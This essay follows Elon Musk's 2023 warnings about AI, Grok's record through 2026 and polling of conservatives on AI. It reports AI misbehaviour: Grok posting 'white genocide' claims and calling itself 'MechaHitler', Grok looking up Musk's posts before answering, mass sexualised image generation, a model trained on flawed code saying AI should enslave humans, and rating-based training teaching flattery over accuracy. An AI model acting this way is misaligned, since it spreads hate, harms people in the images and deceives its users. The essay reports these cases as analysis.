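He preferred to train AI to follow orders first. Musk could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas if he started with curiosity, he could not take it back. Obedience has its own dangers, starting with who gives the orders, the issue that broke up Musk's partnership at OpenAI. But it lets people correct mistakes, which is also why Musk had just told Carlson that he wanted a hardware off switch.

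Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute devoted to AI risk, reject the plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say nobody knows how to make an AI care about truth, and that one which did would be lethal, because free and healthy humans are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. They are more confident that it would be lethal than their argument warrants, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. But it is hard to avoid the narrower conclusion that an AI's interest in humans would not, by itself, guarantee them a decent life and would be a poor guarantee of their survival.

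### Whether ChatGPT was trained to lie

There is better evidence for Musk's political complaint. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. Musk was right about the direction of the slant and right to single out OpenAI, but the models from his own company, xAI, came second.

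A chatbot can lean left without lying, by refusing some requests, choosing which facts come first, or taking sides on a question of values that no fact can settle, such as whether abortion should be legal. The survey measured how people perceived the answers and did not check them for falsehoods.

Musk's complaint is strongest as a claim about how training on human ratings affects a model. Human reviewers grade a chatbot's draft answers, and the company trains it to produce more of what they like. If reviewers mark down a true statement because it offends them, the model learns to put approval ahead of accuracy. It may carry that habit into subjects that have nothing to do with politics and tell its makers what they want to hear, which would make it dangerous.

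Musk also feared that teaching an AI morality could produce its opposite. AI researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the Nintendo character Luigi. Alexander doubted it in 2023, noting that ChatGPT had never started hailing Hitler even though OpenAI had trained it hard against Nazism. Later evidence makes the idea more plausible. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Bad training in one area can therefore affect a model's behavior in others. But this doesn't favor truth-seeking, because a curious AI could also turn into its opposite, which Alexander suggested would prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

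Somebody has to decide what a truth-seeking chatbot should treat as true. Musk objected to programming morality into an AI because "you have to ask whose morality", and the same question applies to contested facts. In June 2025 Grok, the chatbot that TruthGPT had become, told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Most researchers' death counts supported that answer. Musk called it "objectively false", accused Grok of parroting the media and said he was working on it. That month he announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", removing errors, and then train a new model on the result.

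In July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next version named low birth rates, one of his long-standing worries. The New York Times tested successive versions and reported in September that xAI's changes between May and July had moved Grok to the right on more than half of a set of political questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. Neither answer about the biggest threat is a fact that an AI could discover, and Musk simply preferred one of them.

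Even-handedness is a more practical aim, since a tester can ask a model for help from two opposing political positions and compare the quality of the answers without deciding who is right. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025 and scored Grok 4 at 96%, slightly above Anthropic's own models and well above OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%. The result is a success for xAI, and it was reported by a competitor. But it shows only that Grok treats opposing political positions fairly, and Musk promised Carlson much more than that.

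### From TruthGPT to Grok

Musk had registered X.AI Corp in Nevada on March 9, 2023, with himself as sole director, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he had been poaching researchers from Google, according to Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* (2023). He launched xAI publicly on July 12 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". In November the company released Grok to paying users of X, formerly Twitter, and advertised it as a chatbot with a rebellious streak that would answer questions other chatbots refused.

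Musk originally set up xAI as a public benefit corporation. CNBC later reported that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXAI.

In July 2026 Musk was still calling a new version, Grok 4.5, "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but xAI was selling it mainly for coding and office tasks. Alexander had wondered in 2023 how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. xAI has trained a model that does what customers ask, much as its rivals do. That is probably safer than the original plan, but it leaves the curiosity argument untested.

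### The 2025 failures

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering questions on X about baseball and other unrelated topics with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, has often promoted the false claim of a genocide. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It promised to publish the prompts and monitor Grok around the clock.

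The second, worse failure came on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". In its apology, xAI blamed outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts on X. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as confirmation that nobody can engineer an AI's desires, but the evidence is weaker than that because xAI traced the behaviour to written instructions and could remove them. The episode does show that a company can ask for well-substantiated candour and get Nazi propaganda, and that its checks may not catch this before the public does.

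xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Users soon noticed that when they asked about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, abortion or immigration law, it often searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering, as Scientific American reported. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had built it, and looked up what the company or Musk thought. It then changed the instructions to stop this. Nobody seems to have told Grok to defer to Musk, which makes the episode more revealing than a planted instruction would have been. A model described as seeking the truth had worked out, from knowing who owned it, where to look for the right answer.

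### Accuracy and safety in 2026

Grok's factual record is now respectable. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company whose exam rewards models for admitting ignorance. Grok 4.7, released in September, answered 47% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 29%. That rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, so out of every 100 questions, Grok answered about 47 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and mostly declined the rest. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives it a score of about 32. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a slightly revised version of the exam in October with a score of 48.

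In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, gave xAI a D in its index of company safety practices, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI. Around the new year, X users had Grok, xAI's chatbot, digitally undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

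xAI says it has since improved. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes an entirely new set of safeguards and says the model let through only 3.3% of risky requests on a hacking test. The company designed that test itself. These are also the usual industry methods, which teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they owe nothing to the idea that curiosity makes an AI kind.

### The third option

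xAI has competed better than many people expected. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on a broad index of AI ability, level with OpenAI's best entry and just behind two Anthropic models at 63 and 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It also cost less than half as much as those models. John Belton, a fund manager quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), still did not think Musk had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, which had stronger models in reserve.

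Musk predicted that the next version would "exceed all current models", but Grok 4.7 did not. By xAI's own figures, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and electrical engineering but scored 46.3% to Fable's 51.8% on long coding jobs. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on a harder version of the index, and Google held the sixth.

Musk promised Carlson a third option, counting only Google and OpenAI as the first two. Anthropic, an OpenAI offshoot whose stated purpose was safety, had released a chatbot a month earlier. In September 2025 Musk wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". *I was clearly wrong* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's repost of a Washington Examiner story, reports that in July 2026 he admitted he had been "clearly wrong" and called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI".

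On November 10, 2026, Musk wrote that his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). A week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked three other models above Opus 5.5, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Musk expects Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

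## How the interview reached conservatives, and whether it changed their views

### The audience

The second night of the interview, April 18, averaged 3.223 million viewers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tucker Carlson’s final episodes trailed only NBA playoff games in cable TV*. It was Carlson's biggest audience that week, and only NBA playoff games did better on prime-time cable. The first night drew fewer viewers, but more than Friday's 2.646 million, the lowest of the week.

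These were ordinary numbers for Carlson. His March average was 3.3 million, according to Fox News. Adweek (2023) reported that he averaged 3.39 million in the week before the Musk interview and 4.035 million the week before that, when Fox carried a Donald Trump speech live. In a press release, Fox News (2023) attributed the April average of 3.055 million to the Musk and Trump interviews. Adweek suggested only that the interviews had made up for the viewers Fox lost when Carlson left. Musk seems to have kept Carlson's regular audience without adding much to it. That audience was also old, since only about 13% of viewers in that time slot in April were aged 25 to 54.

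About 74 million people voted for Trump in 2020. Even if everyone watching on April 18 had been one of them, and the interview had changed every viewer's mind, a poll of Trump voters would have moved by only about four points. The ratings leave out the probably many people who saw clips online or read about the interview.

Carlson had little time to follow up on the interview. He presented his last show on Friday, April 21, and Fox dismissed him the next Monday without giving a reason. The Los Angeles Times' sources said the decision came from Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox Corporation, while Poynter (2023) attributes it to his son Lachlan and to Suzanne Scott, the head of Fox News. On the day part two aired, Fox agreed to pay the voting machine maker Dominion $787.5 million over false claims about the 2020 election. There is no sign that the Musk interview contributed to Carlson's dismissal.

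### What conservatives heard

On the morning of the first broadcast, Carlson repeated two of Musk's complaints about AI on *Fox & Friends*. He granted that AI might become autonomous and "turn us all into slaves", but said the "deeper problem" was that it would "control our understanding of reality" dishonestly, Fox News reported. He said people could program it to lie "for political effect", and called such influence an "attack on democracy".

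The ranking matters because the two fears call for different remedies. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control would have reason to want the regulator and off switch that Musk described. But a viewer who feared that liberals would use AI to control what people believe had reason to distrust the regulator too, particularly in April 2023, when President Biden would have chosen its head, and to find TruthGPT the more attractive half of Musk's plan.

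Other outlets on the right emphasized different points. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* opened with the need for regulation and didn't mention the charge that developers were training AI to lie until near the end. The Daily BS (2023) led with Carlson asking whether AI could take control and reach a point where people couldn't turn it off. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely." A conservative who read either report would have got the main warning largely intact.

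NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’* combined the two complaints, reporting that Musk believed politically correct training was leading to an AI dystopia. The Christian Post began by asking whether AI would end in "the creation of a digital deity" and finished with Musk's earlier attacks on "woke AI". Many of its readers presumably thought of idolatry, though the article did not make that argument. National Review also covered Twitter.

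An unusual response came from Spiked, a British online magazine that often attacks environmentalists and progressive elites. In *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it*, its chief political writer, O'Neill, was delighted that Musk had accepted Page's label of "speciesist". He compared Page's alleged view with that of the animal-rights protesters who had just disrupted the Grand National horse race, and saw both as signs that elites had lost faith in humanity. But he saw no need to panic about AI, and told Musk to "chill" because "we're a superior species".

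O'Neill confused moral worth with power. People can matter more than machines and still lose to them, and Musk's comparison with chimpanzees was only about who would be in charge. Still, the column is a good example of how a reader on the right could cheer for Musk and ignore his warning.

### Polls before and after

Republicans were wary of AI well before Carlson interviewed Musk. In both 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew (2025). Among adults as a whole, 55% were at least somewhat worried in January 2023 that AI machines could "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", up from 44% in 2015, according to Monmouth University's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023).

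Several pollsters asked about AI in 2023 and broke the answers down by party or past vote. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) covers April 3 to 6, two weeks before the broadcast. Fox's pollsters began calling voters on April 21, three days after part two, and Fox News published the party figures. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) describes a larger poll of 4,415 adults in May. The radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023) gives results from a YouGov survey that August.

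| Poll (2023) | What people were asked about | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 26–30 | Favour a federal AI agency like the one for drugs | 36% | 70% |
| Morning Consult, April 3–6 | Very or somewhat concerned about AI as an existential threat | 64% | 66% |
| Morning Consult, April 3–6 | Support a pause on advanced AI | 61% | 58% |
| Fox News, April 21–24 | Federal regulation of AI very or somewhat important | 71% | 82% |
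| Fox News, April 21–24 | A great deal or some confidence in government to regulate AI properly | 31% | 50% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 9–15 | Agree that AI could threaten humanity | 70% (Trump voters) | 60% (Biden voters) |
| WIOD, August | Believe AI could someday threaten the human race | 78% | 75% |

The apparent rise in Republican support for regulation, from 36% in January to 71% in April, may reflect a difference in the poll questions. Monmouth asked whether people favoured a new federal agency, while Fox asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI and counted "somewhat important" as a yes. A Republican who dislikes new agencies could easily say no to Monmouth and yes to Fox. Republicans' low confidence in government is consistent with this explanation. Musk had asked for roughly the kind of agency Monmouth described, and in January most Republicans didn't want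 one.

The May poll is the best evidence that the interview changed conservatives' views. In early April, Morning Consult found that 65% of Trump voters and 64% of Biden voters were concerned about AI as an existential threat. A month after the interview, Reuters and Ipsos found a ten-point gap, with Trump voters more alarmed, as one would expect if Musk had persuaded Carlson's audience.

It is still weak evidence. One pollster asked how concerned people were, and the other asked whether they agreed that AI could threaten humanity. Someone can think a disaster is possible without worrying much about it, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. A few questions earlier, Morning Consult had also told its respondents that Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a pause, so its "before" group had already heard a short version of Musk's view. By August the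 difference between the parties was three points, though the question was worded differently again.

Other news also makes it hard to isolate the interview's effect. On May 1 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent researchers, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Three days later, the White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies. Either event could have alarmed people who never watched Carlson. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* (2023) mentions Altman's Senate testimony and Musk's CNBC interview alongside the poll, but neither can have affected it, because both took place on May 16, the day after the polling ended.

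Comparing answers to the same question would be better. On April 3, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 46% were very or somewhat concerned, with little difference between the parties. Critics said the preceding questions might have primed people to worry, so YouGov changed them and polled again from April 7 to 11. The result was again 46%. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) puts the figure at 43% on November 20, seven months after the interview.

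Much of that small fall could be chance, and Republicans could have become more worried while Democrats became less so. But the fall is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting increase in fear of extinction that spring, whether caused by Musk or anyone else.

Pew also repeated its wording, so its results for each party can be compared across years. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Among Republicans, it rose from roughly 45% to 59%. Concern rose about as much among Democrats, who were far less likely to be watching Carlson. The arrival of ChatGPT, which reached people in both parties, is a simpler explanation for both increases than the interview.

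Small changes in method can produce large differences in polls like these. In YouGov's second April survey, 43% of people were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Naming a cause seems to make people more worried. The pollsters also disagree about age. Monmouth found the most worry about AI among people aged 55 and over (61%, against 46% of those under 35), while YouGov found adults under 30 twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65. Since the two polls found opposite age patterns, a ten-point party gap that appears in one poll and not in another is weak evidence of a real difference between the parties.

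To isolate the interview's effect, a researcher would have had to question the same people before and after it, and compare viewers with similar people who didn't watch. None of these pollsters did that. Musk may well have persuaded some viewers, but there is no good evidence that he shifted conservative opinion as a whole.

### AI and the American right after 2023

Carlson had been suspicious of automation for years. In 2018 he told the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro that he would ban driverless trucks to protect truckers' jobs. After leaving Fox, he went further than Musk, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan in April 2024 that people should kill AI in its infancy if it was bad for them, and that blowing up data centres would be one way to do it. When he interviewed Altman in 2025, he pressed him on whose morality ChatGPT followed, a concern close to the "deeper problem" he had described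 in 2023.

The first big political fight came in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the final push after abandoning a compromise. She wanted states to be able to protect children and to stop AI from being used to copy musicians' voices. Republican governors objected to Washington overriding their laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House, said she hadn't known the ban was in it and that nobody could tell what AI would be capable of in ten years. Of these arguments, hers is closest to Musk's, but a legislator could reach it without his influence.

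In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies signed their own letter on AI.

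None of these people seems to have credited the Carlson interview. Bannon is especially unlikely to have been converted by it. By 2021 his *War Room* show had an editor, Joe Allen, assigned to transhumanism, the movement to enhance or replace the human body with technology. Bannon regards Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, as part of that movement, and called him "truly evil" in January 2025. Blackburn and the governors had reasons specific to their own states. Musk made the subject familiar to Carlson's audience earlier than most politicians did, which may have helped later campaigners a little, but their campaigns had enough other causes that they would probably have happened anyway.

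At least one account of the split on the right over AI now puts Musk and Carlson on opposite sides. That makes sense, since Musk sells AI and builds data centres, and Carlson has talked about blowing them up. But this division exaggerates their differences, because Musk still warns of AI's dangers.

### Republican opinion in 2026

Republican voters have moved in a different direction from the activists. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from April 17 to 20, 2026, three years after the interview first aired, and reported that 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI. The share was higher, at 57%, among those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, for whom Bannon also claims to speak. Among Democrats, 61% had an unfavourable opinion.

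In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republican concern had already fallen by nine points in two years, while Democratic concern had kept rising. In a March 2026 Fox News poll, 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023. Fox News reported that Democrats and liberals were among the groups with the biggest increases. Trump's support for the AI industry is a likely reason for this shift between the parties, since many voters follow a president of their own party and react against one from the other.

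When Fox asked voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, the share who said they were afraid or called it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in June 2026, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. The share calling it innovative or helpful doubled to 14%.

Republicans like AI, but most still want it regulated. In May 2026, 77% of them said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 83% of Democrats, according to Fox News (2026). In an AI Policy Institute poll described in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Majorities in both parties said the government had done too little in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey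 *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

This is fairly close to what Musk asked for in 2023. But early in 2026, 63% of voters still lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, which Fox News called largely consistent with 2023. In a Fox News poll in May, about six in ten Republicans said the United States should act independently of other countries on AI, while about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with them. An AI that escaped control would be a problem for every country, so the Republican preference for acting alone fits better with fear of foreign rivals or foreign rules than with Musk's original warning.

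In the June poll, Republicans were divided over whether big technology companies or big government posed the greater threat to the country. Carlson had combined the two dangers, describing companies that controlled information for political ends. Very conservative voters still chose government as the greater threat, by 11 points. Fewer than six in ten Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with about seven in ten Democrats.

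On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and some Republicans openly disagreed with him. Meanwhile, Fox's hosts were reportedly trying to calm conservative anger over AI.
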